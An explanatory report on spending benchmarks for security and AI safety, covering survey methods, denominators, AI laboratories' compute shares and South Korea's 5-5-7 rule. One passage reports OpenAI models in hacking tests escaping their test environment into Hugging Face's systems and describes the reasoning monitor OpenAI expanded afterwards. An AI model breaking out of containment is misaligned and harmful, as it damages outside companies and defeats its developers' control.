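# Spending benchmarks for safety and security in AI organisations

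## What a spending benchmark is and what it divides by what

A spending benchmark is a published figure for the share of budget, staff or computing power that comparable organisations give to some purpose, or that somebody advises them to give. Companies have used such figures for years to decide how much to spend on computer security. People who run, criticise or hope to regulate AI laboratories now use the same kind of figure for AI safety.

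The finance chief of an AI laboratory has a particular reason to want a spending benchmark, because nobody can observe the accidents that spending on security and safety prevents. Money for a new data centre shows up later as customers served. But a year in which nobody stole the company's models may come from good defences or from luck, and the accounts look the same in both cases. So the finance chief looks at what others spend. IANS, a research firm that surveys security executives, reports in its *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) that ratios of this kind come up often in discussions with finance chiefs, chief executives and boards.

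Late in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off training its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. As Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it also moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. To judge whether that is a lot of people, one has to choose what to divide the number by and whose result to compare it with.

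A spending benchmark needs a numerator (the spending counted as security or safety), a denominator (the total it is divided by) and a comparison group (the organisations a reader compares their own share with). For example, IANS reports that security made up 10.9% of IT spending in 2025. The numerator is the security budget, the denominator is the IT budget, and the comparison group is the organisations of 587 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who run an organisation's security and ask for its budget. A CISO can narrow that group to companies of similar size in the same industry.

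AI laboratories have few peers to compare themselves with. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they publish little about their budgets. A laboratory could compare itself with software firms, which have similar staff and tools, or with banks or arms manufacturers, which may face attackers more like its own. There is no neutral rule for choosing between these groups, and the choice can change the result of the comparison.

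### Security, safety and the work between them

Security means protecting an organisation's systems, data and model weights from theft, intrusion and misuse. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. AI safety means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, through alignment research, testing, monitoring, and safeguards against people who would use a model to do damage.

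In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as dealing with unintended harm and security as dealing with deliberate attacks. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system may guard its data well but give biased diagnoses. Common usage does not follow this distinction. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. Even under their own definitions, a single product feature can involve both. They list content filters among safety mechanisms, but an attacker who tricks a model into ignoring its filters is a security matter. A budget officer would have to decide whether to count the salary of an engineer who hardens the filter against such attacks as safety or security spending.

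Some work counts as both safety and security. Protecting model weights is security work, but it also serves safety, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Monitoring AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, is another example. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. The incident was both a security breach at Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to control its own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI then expanded. The system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before acting and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the safety, security and research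 teams. Each of these teams could enter the system in its own budget, and if two of them do, the company's total for safety and security counts the same money twice.

It is also hard to decide how much of a building project counts as security spending. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is writing its own replacements for software it used to get from outside suppliers. An accountant might record the full cost of such a cluster as security spending, or only the extra cost over an ordinary cluster, which is surely much smaller. Neither method includes the delay in training, possibly the most expensive measure of all, because a postponed model is not an expense.

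Training a model to follow instructions is harder still to classify. Lin and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety mechanism. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more helpful, which customers pay for. Suppose a laboratory uses $150 million of compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models) on alignment research and testing, and another $600 million on training models to follow instructions, out of $15 billion in total. Its safety share is 1% without the instruction training and 5% with it.

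Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety in a sample week of July 2026, and that the company counted work as capability if it served safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that would classify under capabilities any work that improves them, whatever it does for safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

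Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain the reasoning behind strictness most clearly, in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want a definition that could support a limit on capabilities work, and they expect companies to reframe their projects to escape it. They would therefore rather class some harmless work as capabilities than miss some capabilities work. They note that the most robust definition would class everything a company does as capabilities, but this would leave the company no room to spend its remaining compute on safety.

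That lopsidedness makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but a safety share calculated the same way will probably be too low. A careful laboratory that uses the strict rule will look worse than a careless one that counts generously, so nobody can rank laboratories by their own figures until they all use the same rule.

### The four usual denominators

Security benchmarks traditionally divide security spending by **IT spending**, a rough proxy for how many systems somebody could attack. This works tolerably well for an insurer or a retailer, but at an AI laboratory it is unclear whether the enormous sums spent on compute count as IT spending.

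**Revenue** is a convenient denominator because listed companies publish it and it means much the same thing in every industry. However, it reflects what a company can afford better than what it has to protect. It can also change very quickly at a young laboratory. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Revenue thus grew about fourteenfold, and compute spending almost fourfold. If the company's security budget had grown at the same rate as compute spending, it would have stayed the same as a share of compute spending but fallen by nearly three quarters as a share of revenue.

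**Headcount** appeals to outsiders because job titles are easier to find than budgets. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* used an estimate by the data firm Glass.ai, which searched public profiles and found 373 people in full-time safety work at four laboratories with more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic objected that safety there is "not siloed into one function". The objection is self-serving but has some merit, because such a count either treats an engineer who spends one day a week on safety as a full-time safety worker or leaves them out. Glass.ai also included bug bounty participants, outsiders whom companies pay for reporting flaws, who may well be missing from the total number of employees.

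**Research budget or compute** is the denominator in most debates about AI safety. Safety and capabilities research compete for the same chips and often the same people, so safety's share indicates which gets priority. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development.

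But "compute" can mean several totals. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure in which 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and development, 4% to other research and development, 4% to classifiers that detect misuse and 21% to serving customers, with 7% idle. If all the non-capabilities research counts as safety work (a generous assumption, since some of it could be product development), safety accounts for 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute. Adding the misuse classifiers brings safety to 8% of all compute. The choice of total also matters for OpenAI's monitoring system, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the models it monitors. The Next Web notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored work were a tenth of the total, the system would use 2% of the total.

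Compute spending also grows faster than most budgets. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at 433 million dollars in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A security budget fixed at 1% of that spending would have been about 4 million dollars in 2023 and would be close to 400 million a year at the later rate. The threat may have grown that much too, but the percentage is not evidence that it has.

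### One laboratory, four ratios

A hypothetical laboratory with 4,000 staff and 20 billion dollars of yearly revenue illustrates the difference. It spends 400 million dollars on office IT (laptops, email, business software and internal networks) and 15 billion on compute. Its security budget is 200 million dollars, and 240 of its staff work in security.

These proportions are plausible. The laboratory earns 5 million dollars per employee, while Anthropic earned 6.6 million per employee over twelve months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The laboratory spends 75% of its revenue on compute. The Indian Express puts Anthropic's figure at 55% for the first half of 2026 and 201% for the first half of 2025.

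The last column of the table below applies IANS's averages for 2025, 10.9% of IT spending and 0.69% of revenue, to the invented laboratory.

| Denominator | Size | Security's share | Security budget at the survey average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office IT | $400 million | 50% | $44 million |
| Office IT and compute | $15.4 billion | 1.3% | $1.68 billion |
| Revenue | $20 billion | 1% | $138 million |
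| Staff | 4,000 people | 6% | – |

Each row describes the same locks, guards and software, but how the laboratory compares with others depends on the denominator. As a share of office IT spending, its security spending is more than four times the average. If compute counts as IT, the share falls to about an eighth of the average. As a share of revenue, it is somewhat higher than at the laboratory's peers. The 6% of staff looks large beside the 1% of revenue mainly because AI laboratories employ few people relative to the money that passes through them.

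Everyone involved could easily pick the row that suits them. A CISO who wants more money would count compute as IT, and a chief executive answering a journalist would not. The CISO could argue that the weights, which a thief would most want, sit on machines that the office figure leaves out. But compute money goes largely on chips and electricity, and a cluster twice the size is not obviously twice as hard to guard. If the laboratory doubled its compute and changed nothing else, security would fall from 1.3% to under 0.7% of the wider IT total.

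The survey average probably does not apply to such a company on either reading, because it comes from organisations in many industries, few of which can have a compute bill almost forty times their office IT spending.

### Description, advice, promise and floor

The same percentage can describe what organisations do or recommend what they should do. "6% of staff in security" may be the average share in some group of organisations, which anyone with the data can check. It may also be advice that a laboratory ought to have that share, which needs an argument about what the 6% would achieve. The proposal that a third of AI research budgets should go to safety is advice, so no survey of current spending could confirm or refute it.

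Descriptions of spending are easily taken as advice on how much to spend. IANS's *The Latest Security Budget Trends & Benchmarks* offers its survey data to security leaders as a way to "justify budget and headcount requests". But an average shows only what peers spend, and they may all be spending too little. IANS reports that only 11% of CISOs in the survey considered their teams adequately staffed. CISOs have an obvious interest in saying their teams are understaffed, so this does not prove that the average is too low. It does mean that the people who supplied the figures do not regard them as a standard for adequate spending.

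A promise is a share that a laboratory publicly commits to. A promise of 6% of staff, for example, needs to specify which staff are included, who counts them, and from what date. A promise that doesn't define its denominator is hard to break and therefore worth little.

A floor is a minimum share that a rule or promise requires, and a legal floor adds an authority that can inspect the books and punish a shortfall. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. A floor for safety alone does not specify which other use of compute has to shrink, so in Gan's economic model two laboratories could meet the same floor and develop new capabilities at different speeds. Taking compute from customers leaves the arrival dates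 of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capabilities research delays them. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves customers with worse models later on than they would otherwise have had.

Any of these figures becomes a target once somebody gains by reaching it or is penalised for missing it. An enforced floor is a target from the start. A survey average becomes one when, say, a board ties a CISO's bonus to matching it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring well. The economist Charles Goodhart first proposed the law in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures broke down, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The easiest way to hit a target for a spending share is relabelling, which means moving existing spending into the favoured category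 without changing what anyone does. A laboratory that uses 1% of its compute for safety and another 4% for instruction training could report 5% by counting both as safety.

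## How security surveys arrive at their reference shares

The figure of 10.9% of IT spending comes from a survey of security executives that IANS and its partner Artico Search, a recruitment firm, ran between April and August 2025. They asked how large the executives' budgets were, how fast the budgets had grown and what the money was spent on, and received 587 replies.

### From questionnaire to headline

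IANS first invites the previous year's respondents, whom it has already vetted, and then recruits new ones. It doesn't pay respondents, but it gives them a free copy of the results. They may skip questions if they lack the information, so the average share of IT spending may be based on fewer than 587 answers. In 2025, 88% of respondents worked in the United States. Financial services and technology each made up 21% of the sample, and government 3%. About a quarter of the companies had revenue below $400 million, and 8% had more than $20 billion.

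The sample includes only companies with a CISO willing to take the time for a benchmark survey, so it probably leans towards companies that take security seriously.

IANS screens for fake respondents and errors, but the budgets are self-reported. Each CISO presumably reports whatever the company books under security, and what that includes changes over time. Steve Martano of Artico Search comments in the IANS report that five years ago most CISOs did not own identity management, the systems that control who can log in to what, whereas nearly all do today. When a company moves that work from the IT department to the CISO, security's share of IT spending rises without any new spending. Such transfers may account for some of the rise from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024.

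Some companies also move work out of the security budget. RH-ISAC is an association through which retail and hospitality companies share information about attacks. Its survey, *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026), quotes a retail CISO who saved money by transferring work to business units, so that "it doesn't have to be in our budget". In the same survey, 47% of CISOs were responsible for product security and only 12% for physical security. An AI laboratory that counts its guards as security spending would be comparing itself with companies that mostly leave them out.

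IANS then takes the mean, which gives every company the same weight regardless of size. Suppose a small company spends $2 million of a $10 million IT budget on security, and a large one spends $50 million of $1 billion. Their shares are 20% and 5%, so the mean is 12.5%, but the two companies spend only about 5% of their combined IT budget on security. If the large company used 12.5% as its benchmark, it would more than double its security budget because of a much smaller company's spending.

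Both publishers do business with the CISOs they survey. IANS sells them advice, peer contacts and consulting, and Artico Search recruits them for companies. IANS states that no third party pays for the research or influences it. Respondents also have an interest in the results, since they can use them in their own budget requests. But one respondent who overstated their share by five percentage points would raise an average of 587 answers by less than a hundredth of a point, so they have little reason to exaggerate. Errors are more likely to arise because CISOs don't know the IT budget well, since someone else usually runs it.

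Who a publisher surveys probably matters more than any of this. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, reports that 45% of CISOs in IANS's newer 2026 edition had seen their budgets increase. Cognizant, which sells technology services, polled 201 senior security leaders at American companies for *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) and found that 97% had seen an increase, with 43% reporting one of more than 15%. The two surveys can't both describe American companies in general, and budget changes over a few months couldn't explain a gap that wide.

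The last step is publicising the results. Hildreth (2025) announced in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* that budget growth had dropped to a five-year low of 4% and that security's share of IT spending had declined. Other people then repeat the figures and lose details. *Security share of IT budget*, a web page for security leaders, calls the IANS average a median. It also compares the 4% with a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide security spending will grow by about 12.5% in 2026, and argues that both can be true only if the money is concentrating among fewer buyers or moving between products.

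The 4% and 12.5% figures are not directly comparable. The 4% is the IANS average over mostly American companies in 2025, while the 12.5% is the expected growth of a world total in 2026. A bank with a $1 billion security budget counts a thousand times as much in the world total as a company with a $1 million budget, but the two count equally in the IANS average.

### A falling share and a growing budget

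Security's share of IT spending fell from 11.9% in 2024 to 10.9% in 2025, although security budgets grew by 4% on average. If the same companies had answered in both years, their IT spending would have had to grow by about 13.5%. For example, a company that spent $100 million on IT in 2024, including $11.9 million on security, would have a security budget of about $12.4 million after a 4% increase. That equals 10.9% of IT spending if the IT total rises to about $113.5 million. In general, the required growth is (1 + g) × old share ÷ new share − 1, where g is the growth of the security budget.

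IANS itself gives this explanation, noting that companies were spending more on AI and cloud infrastructure and catching up on software purchases they had put off. The falling share therefore did not reflect a cut in security spending, at least for the average company.

The median CISO had no budget increase in 2025, when 47% reported a larger budget, 39% a flat one and 15% a smaller one. With a flat budget, IT spending would have needed to grow by only about 9% for the share to fall as far as it did. Median growth was also zero in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, while Lagonsin gives average growth of 5%. A minority of companies with large increases can raise the average without changing the median.

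The calculation also assumes a constant sample, which IANS does not have. Applying the same formula to each year shows how much this matters.

| Year | Security's share of IT spending | Average growth of security budgets | IT growth needed to reconcile the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.6% | – | – |
| 2021 | 9.9% | 16% | 1% |
| 2022 | 9.9% | 17% | 17% |
| 2023 | 11.6% | 6% | −10% |
| 2024 | 11.9% | 8% | 5% |
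| 2025 | 10.9% | 4% | 13.5% |

According to the last column, companies cut their IT spending by a tenth in 2023. IANS describes growth in core IT spending in those years as in the low single digits, which hardly fits a fall of 10% or a rise of 17%. Security's share of revenue also rose from 0.48% to 0.63% in 2023 while security budgets grew by 6%, which would mean revenue fell by 19%. It is much more likely that different companies answered in 2023, or that the same ones estimated differently.

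If changes in the sample can move the share by 1.7 points in one year, they could also explain part of the one-point fall in 2025. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) supports the explanation about IT spending. Among 355 CISOs at companies with more than $1 billion of revenue, security budgets rose by 5% in 2025 but fell as a share of IT spending, because AI and other infrastructure took a disproportionate part of the new money. However, this evidence comes from the same two firms and probably in part from the same respondents. By contrast, RH-ISAC found that security's share of IT in retail and hospitality rose from 5.7% to 5.8%.

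If an AI laboratory's compute spending grows fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's roughly does, and its security budget triples, security spending would still fall by a quarter relative to compute spending.

### Why the published ratios cannot be combined

In RH-ISAC's averages for 2025, companies spent 3.9% of revenue on IT, 0.75% of revenue on security and 5.8% of their IT budget on security. Dividing 0.75 by 3.9 puts security at about 19% of IT spending, more than three times the reported 5.8%.

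A retailer with $10 billion of revenue could use the same report to justify spending $75 million a year on security, by following the revenue benchmark, or about $23 million, by multiplying the other two averages.

RH-ISAC surveyed its members from mid-December 2025, and 193 of 335 replied. It also invited 300 non-members, of whom eight replied. The report gives this response rate as 0.026%, but it is 2.7%. The answers were in brackets, such as "4%–5%", and RH-ISAC averaged the midpoints. For IT as a share of revenue and security as a share of IT, it left out everyone in the top bracket, "more than 10%", because an open-ended bracket has no midpoint. In a footnote, RH-ISAC acknowledges that the three figures do not fit together, probably because of the brackets and the respondents' estimates, and warns against treating them as exact.

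The omission lowers the average considerably, since 19% of respondents said that security took more than 10% of their IT budget. Leaving this group out of the published bracket shares reproduces the 5.8%. Counting them at exactly 10%, the bottom of their bracket, gives 6.6%, so the true average must be higher. But the omission explains little of the mismatch, because restoring the top bracket for IT spending in the same way raises IT from 3.9% of revenue to at least 4.4%, and 0.75 divided by 4.4 is still 17%.

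More of the mismatch probably comes from the lowest bracket for security's share of revenue, which runs from 0% to 0.5% and contains 53% of respondents. RH-ISAC counts all of them at the midpoint, 0.25%. A retailer that spends 2% of its revenue on IT, and 5% of that on security, spends 0.1% of its revenue on security but is counted as spending two and a half times as much.

Some respondents must also have guessed badly. To spend more than 0.5% of revenue on security, a company has to spend more than 5% of revenue on IT or more than 10% of its IT budget on security, because 10% of 5% is 0.5%. About 30% of respondents reported IT spending above 5% of revenue, and 19% reported security spending above 10% of the IT budget. So at most 49% of companies could spend more than 0.5% of revenue on security, yet 47% said they did. These answers are consistent only if the two groups barely overlap and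 nearly every company in them spends more than 0.5%. Many would spend less. For example, a company that spends 6% of revenue on IT and 6% of its IT budget on security spends 0.36% of revenue on security.

Survey averages can be inconsistent with each other even when every company answers exactly. Suppose a shop chain spends 1% of revenue on IT and 4% of its IT budget on security, which is 0.04% of revenue. A hotel chain spends 10% of revenue on IT and 10% of its IT budget on security, which is 1% of revenue. On average, the two spend 5.5% of revenue on IT and 0.52% on security. Dividing the second average by the first suggests that security takes about 9.5% of IT budgets, but the average of the two companies' security shares is 7%. The hotel chain accounts for most of both revenue averages because it spends so much on IT, while the 7% average gives the two companies equal weight. To make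 the three figures agree, a benchmark user has to calculate them all from the same companies' combined totals.

RH-ISAC's median brackets are much more consistent with each other than the averages. The medians are about 3% of revenue for IT, 6% to 7% of the IT budget for security, and less than 0.5% of revenue for security. Since 6.5% of 3% is about 0.2%, the three are compatible. Medians, like means, need not multiply together exactly, but a handful of very high answers cannot pull medians upwards. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reported the three averages but not the medians or the footnote.

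### What other surveys measure

European figures come from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which surveys organisations in the sectors covered by NIS 2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* reports that information security made up 9% of IT investment in 2023, up from 7.1% in 2022. Median IT spending was €15 million, and median security spending doubled from €0.7 million to €1.4 million. Dividing the €1.4 million by the €15 million gives 9.3%, close to the reported 9%.

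The doubling in security spending may well be partly due to a change in who answered, since that edition included sectors and entities that had only recently come under the directive. Security's share of IT spending rose by only about a quarter, so a true doubling would mean that IT spending grew by roughly half in one year. A year later, ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2025) drew on 1,080 professionals, 83% of them at large enterprises. ComplexDiscovery's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report* puts the median security budget in that edition at €1.5 million, hardly more than in the previous one.

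Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) gives a lower figure than IANS. Avasant, a consultancy that sells IT benchmarks, reports that security rose from about 2% of the total IT budget to around 7% over a decade, whereas IANS's figure was already 8.6% in 2020. Benchmark buyers who want a small security budget will naturally prefer Avasant's figure, and there is no obvious way to tell which firm is more accurate.

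Gartner and Forrester, two of the best-known research firms, keep most of their benchmarks for clients. Gartner's *Consult the Board* (2024) compares security budgets with revenue and IT budgets, but it covers only 23 members of a Gartner research board, so each makes up more than 4% of the sample. Many of Gartner's public figures are market forecasts. For example, Gartner (2026) expects Indian organisations to spend $3.4 billion on information security in 2026, 11.7% more than in 2025. That figure has no denominator, such as revenue or total IT spending, so a company cannot derive its own share from it. Forrester's *2026 Security Budgets And Priorities Benchmarks, Global* (2026) requires a client login, and its public summary contains no percentages.

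BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) presents a survey of 302 security leaders, conducted with the expert network GLG. The survey covers changes in security budgets but not their share of IT spending or revenue. BCG reports that more than 80% of respondents were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027, whereas 64% of CISOs in IANS's 2026 edition expected an increase in 2027.

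| Survey | Sample | Latest figure | Denominator | How the publisher forms it | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | 587 CISOs, 88% in the US | 10.9%; 0.69% | IT spending; revenue | Mean of self-reported answers | April–August 2025 |
| RH-ISAC | 201 retail and hospitality CISOs | 5.8%; 0.75% | IT budget; revenue | Mean of bracket midpoints | From December 2025 |
| ENISA, 2024 edition | 1,350 organisations in the EU | 9% | IT investment | Information security as a share of IT | 2023 spending |
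| ENISA, 2025 edition | 1,080 professionals in the EU | €1.5 million | None | Median security budget | Published December 2025 |
| Gartner | 23 research board members | For clients | Revenue; IT budget | Survey summary | Published August 2024 |
| Forrester | For clients | For clients | For clients | For clients | Published February 2026 |
| BCG and GLG | 302 security leaders | Over 80% raising budgets | None | Share of respondents | March 2026 |

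### Differences by size, sector and staff

Security's share of revenue falls steeply as companies grow. Jones (2026) reports in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that, in IANS's 2026 edition, budgets range from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at companies above $10 billion. A $1 million budget is 1% of $100 million in revenue, while $30 million is 0.3% of $10 billion. The average of 0.69% lies between these shares and doesn't describe companies at either end. For the hypothetical laboratory with $20 billion of revenue, 0.3% would mean a security budget of $60 million, rather than the $138 million based on the average.

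However, Avasant finds that company size has little influence on security's share of IT spending. Both findings can hold if small companies spend a larger part of their revenue on IT, which seems plausible because any company needs some minimum of systems and software.

Sectors are harder to compare because their figures often come from different surveys. Retail and hospitality, at 5.8% of IT budgets, look far below the IANS average of 10.9%. Part of that gap may be real, but part comes from RH-ISAC's dropped top bracket. Financial Express' *Firms brace for wider AI cyber risks, likely to raise spending* gives a general benchmark of 8–10% of IT budgets, and 10–15% for banking, financial services, insurance and healthcare. The article cites no survey for these shares. It also reports industry executives' forecast that Indian companies may have to spend 15–20%, and several of the executives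 it quotes work for companies that sell security products.

How a company is funded may affect its security budget as much as its sector does. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in IANS's 2026 edition, 71% of companies with venture capital backing raised their security budgets, against 52% of listed companies. IANS names ownership and financial performance as the two organisational factors that matter most for budget growth. According to Lagonsin, 48% of CISOs with larger budgets gave increased business or operational risk as the reason, while only 3% gave a major breach in their industry. An average of such budgets therefore reflects what companies could afford as well as what they had to defend against.

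RH-ISAC publishes the sizes of security teams, which are more useful than a single staffing ratio. Among companies with less than $2 billion of revenue, 58% have at most five security staff, including contractors. The share with 100 or more is 35% among companies with revenue of $10 billion to $25 billion, and 78% among those above $25 billion. The hypothetical laboratory, with 240 security staff, would thus be in the top third of retailers and hotel chains with comparable revenue, although those companies also have shops, tills and far more employees to protect.

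### AI laboratories in the samples

IANS classes a fifth of its respondents as "tech" and does not say whether any of them work at a company that trains frontier models. Even if some did, they would barely change the average. If five such companies had answered, each with security at 1.3% of an IT budget that includes compute, and the other 582 companies averaged 10.9%, the overall average would be about 10.8%. Users of the benchmark could not tell from that figure that the five were included or how much they spent on security.

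The surveys' denominator, IT spending, also suits AI laboratories poorly. A 13.5% rise in IT spending was enough to break a trend of several years in the IANS figures, and a laboratory's compute can grow by that much in about a month. Most of the surveyed companies rent software and cloud services to run some other business, and their security spending covers laptops, customer records and payment systems. A laboratory has to protect its model weights as well as all of these.

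Spending ratios don't account for differences between attackers. When RH-ISAC asked CISOs for their main sources of trouble, 54% named attacks through suppliers, 34% ransomware and other malware, and 33% phishing. Much of this is crime for profit, and a criminal can move on to an easier victim when one company becomes too expensive to attack. A foreign intelligence service that wants model weights has no equally good substitute for them and doesn't need to make a profit. A laboratory could therefore match the average spending of companies that face mostly criminals and still be easy for a state to breach. A survey of retailers or insurers can't show how much more the laboratory would need to spend, because that depends on the attacker.

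Surveys have begun to cover the security of AI systems, but mainly at companies that use AI. IANS (2026) surveyed 113 CISOs in a broad range of industries in April and May 2026. Respondents with mature AI security programmes rated their present risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, and those with immature programmes at 7.8. The CISOs rated both their programmes and their risk themselves, so the gap may partly reflect confidence. A companion IANS report found that only 29% of organisations had carried out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack the system. BCG asked only 70 people about safeguards for AI systems and agents. AI laboratories appear in the BCG survey as suppliers, and 64% of respondents use their models or services as security tools.

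None of this yields a spending share for AI developers. The closest figure is from IANS's 2026 edition, in which AI security tools take 3% of the average security budget, according to Lagonsin. But the top priority for new spending in that edition was AI *for* security, meaning tools that help a company defend its ordinary systems, and a laboratory also has to protect the AI itself. Reported growth in such spending also varies with how companies budget for it. About 70% of organisations with a separate budget line for AI reported increased AI funding, compared with 42% of those that fund it from the security budget and 31% of those that fund it from IT, data or innovation budgets. A separate line may attract money, companies may create one when they have already decided to spend more, or having one may help them notice increases they would otherwise have missed.

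## Shares that governments have recommended or required

After a damaging hack of a financial firm in April 2011, South Korea's financial regulators turned foreign survey averages into official minimums, which became known as the 5-5-7 rule. According to *A Study on IT Outsourcing Policy Based on Operational Risks* (Choi, Yun and Lee, 2014), IT staff had to make up at least 5% of a firm's employees, security staff at least 5% of its IT staff, and security at least 7% of its IT budget.

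### What the 5-5-7 rule required

To meet the rule, a bank with 10,000 employees needed 500 IT staff and 25 security staff. If its IT budget was 200 billion won, it had to set aside at least 14 billion won for security.

But a bank could miss these shares without breaking the law. *A Study of Proper Workforce Calculation on the Each Information Security Work* (Park and Kim, 2017) reproduces the regulation, which required firms to "endeavour" to reach the three shares. A firm that fell short had to explain on its website, within a month of the end of its business year, why it had done so and how this affected the protection of its customers. The main penalty was therefore embarrassment, which made the rule stricter than advice but weaker than a binding minimum.

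The counting method made the staff shares easier to reach. *A study on Information Protection Manpower and Budget Adequacy* (Lim and Kim, 2016) reports that the total number of employees excluded outsourced workers. Yet a 2014 guideline from the Financial Supervisory Service, Korea's financial watchdog, let firms count recognised outsourced workers and the staff of IT subsidiaries as IT staff. A bank with 10,000 employees could meet the IT staff share with 250 IT staff of its own and 250 recognised contractors, although only 2.5% of its employees worked in IT.

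### Where the numbers came from

According to Lim and Kim, Korean regulators blamed a series of breaches on low spending and wanted to reach foreign levels quickly, so they made the average share at foreign financial firms the minimum for Korean ones. In June 2011 the watchdog recommended that security take at least 5% of IT budgets. The share at Korean financial firms was 3.2% at the end of 2010, and Lim and Kim infer that the regulators were aiming for the global average of 4.6%. Lim and Kim do not explain why the rule then set the share at 7%.

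Their account of the staff share is also shaky. They say the requirement that 5% of IT staff work in security started from a global average of 4.1% at the end of 2012. But they also trace the rule to the 2011 attack, and a 2012 figure cannot have guided a decision made in 2011. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction by two outside researchers, not the regulators' published derivation.

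Making the average share a minimum raises the average, so a second regulator who copies the new average will set a higher minimum than the first, even though neither has learned anything about attackers. Suppose three banks give security 2%, 4% and 9% of their IT budgets, an average of 5%. If a regulator makes 5% the minimum, the first two banks move up to 5% and the average rises to 6.3%.

Lim and Kim apply the same reasoning to later data. Since averages had risen by 2014, they propose raising the minimums for security to 8% of IT staff and 9% of IT budgets. Korean financial firms spent an average of 10.3% of their IT budgets on security that year, so a firm at that average could have spent less and still met the proposed minimum.

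| Figure for security's share of IT budgets | Status | Likely basis | Share at Korean financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (June 2011) | Regulator's recommendation | Global average of 4.6% | 3.2% at the end of 2010 |
| 7% (5-5-7 rule) | Duty to endeavour or explain | Foreign averages, according to Lim and Kim | 9.2% in 2013 |
| 9% (2016) | Proposal by Lim and Kim | Average of 9.6% in finance worldwide in 2014 | 10.3% in 2014 |

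The figures in the first column nearly double in five years. None is based on an estimate of how much protection a bank needs or what a given amount of money would buy.

### How banks and insurers responded

Security's share of financial firms' IT budgets roughly tripled between the end of 2010 and 2014 and has hardly moved since. It was 9.8% in 2019, according to Bank of Korea figures reported by Kim in *Last Year Financial Institutions' IT Budget 7.2 Trillion Won*, and 9.6% for finance and insurance, according to Jun (2025) in *Financial watchdog chief warns Korean firms underinvest in cybersecurity amid hacks*.

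The rule may have caused some of this rise, but probably not all of it. Firms that cared only about the rule would have stopped near 7%. The 2011 attack gave firms a reason to spend more regardless of the rule, and security's share was also rising abroad, though only from 4.6% to 6.1% across all industries by 2014. Firms may also have relabelled some existing spending as security, but the number of security employees grew from 447 in 2012 to 770 in 2014, which suggests that at least part of the increase was real.

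Individual banks' security budgets fluctuated much more than the sector's share. Park and Kim list the budgets of 18 banks, which together fell by 22% between 2012 and 2013. (They report 29% because they divided by the later total instead of the earlier one.) Almost all of the fall came from NH, whose budget dropped by 63%, while seven banks spent more. A budget can drop like this the year after a large purchase, such as new security systems, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the bank is neglecting security.

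In the Bank of Korea figures available for this report, in-house IT staff never reached 5% of employees. *Financial Sector Reduces Workforce but IT Staff Increases* (Kim) reports that their share rose from 3.4% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2020. By then, outsourced workers made up 57.8% of the total IT workforce, so many firms could still have met the 5% rule by counting contractors. Of the 118 firms with an executive-level CISO, only 25 had a CISO with no other role.

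### Whether the floor became a ceiling

Park and Kim complain that most financial firms met the 5% share for security staff and did no more, whatever their size or workload. They argue that because security spending brings in no revenue, some managers treat the regulator's minimum as sufficient until a breach forces them to rebuild.

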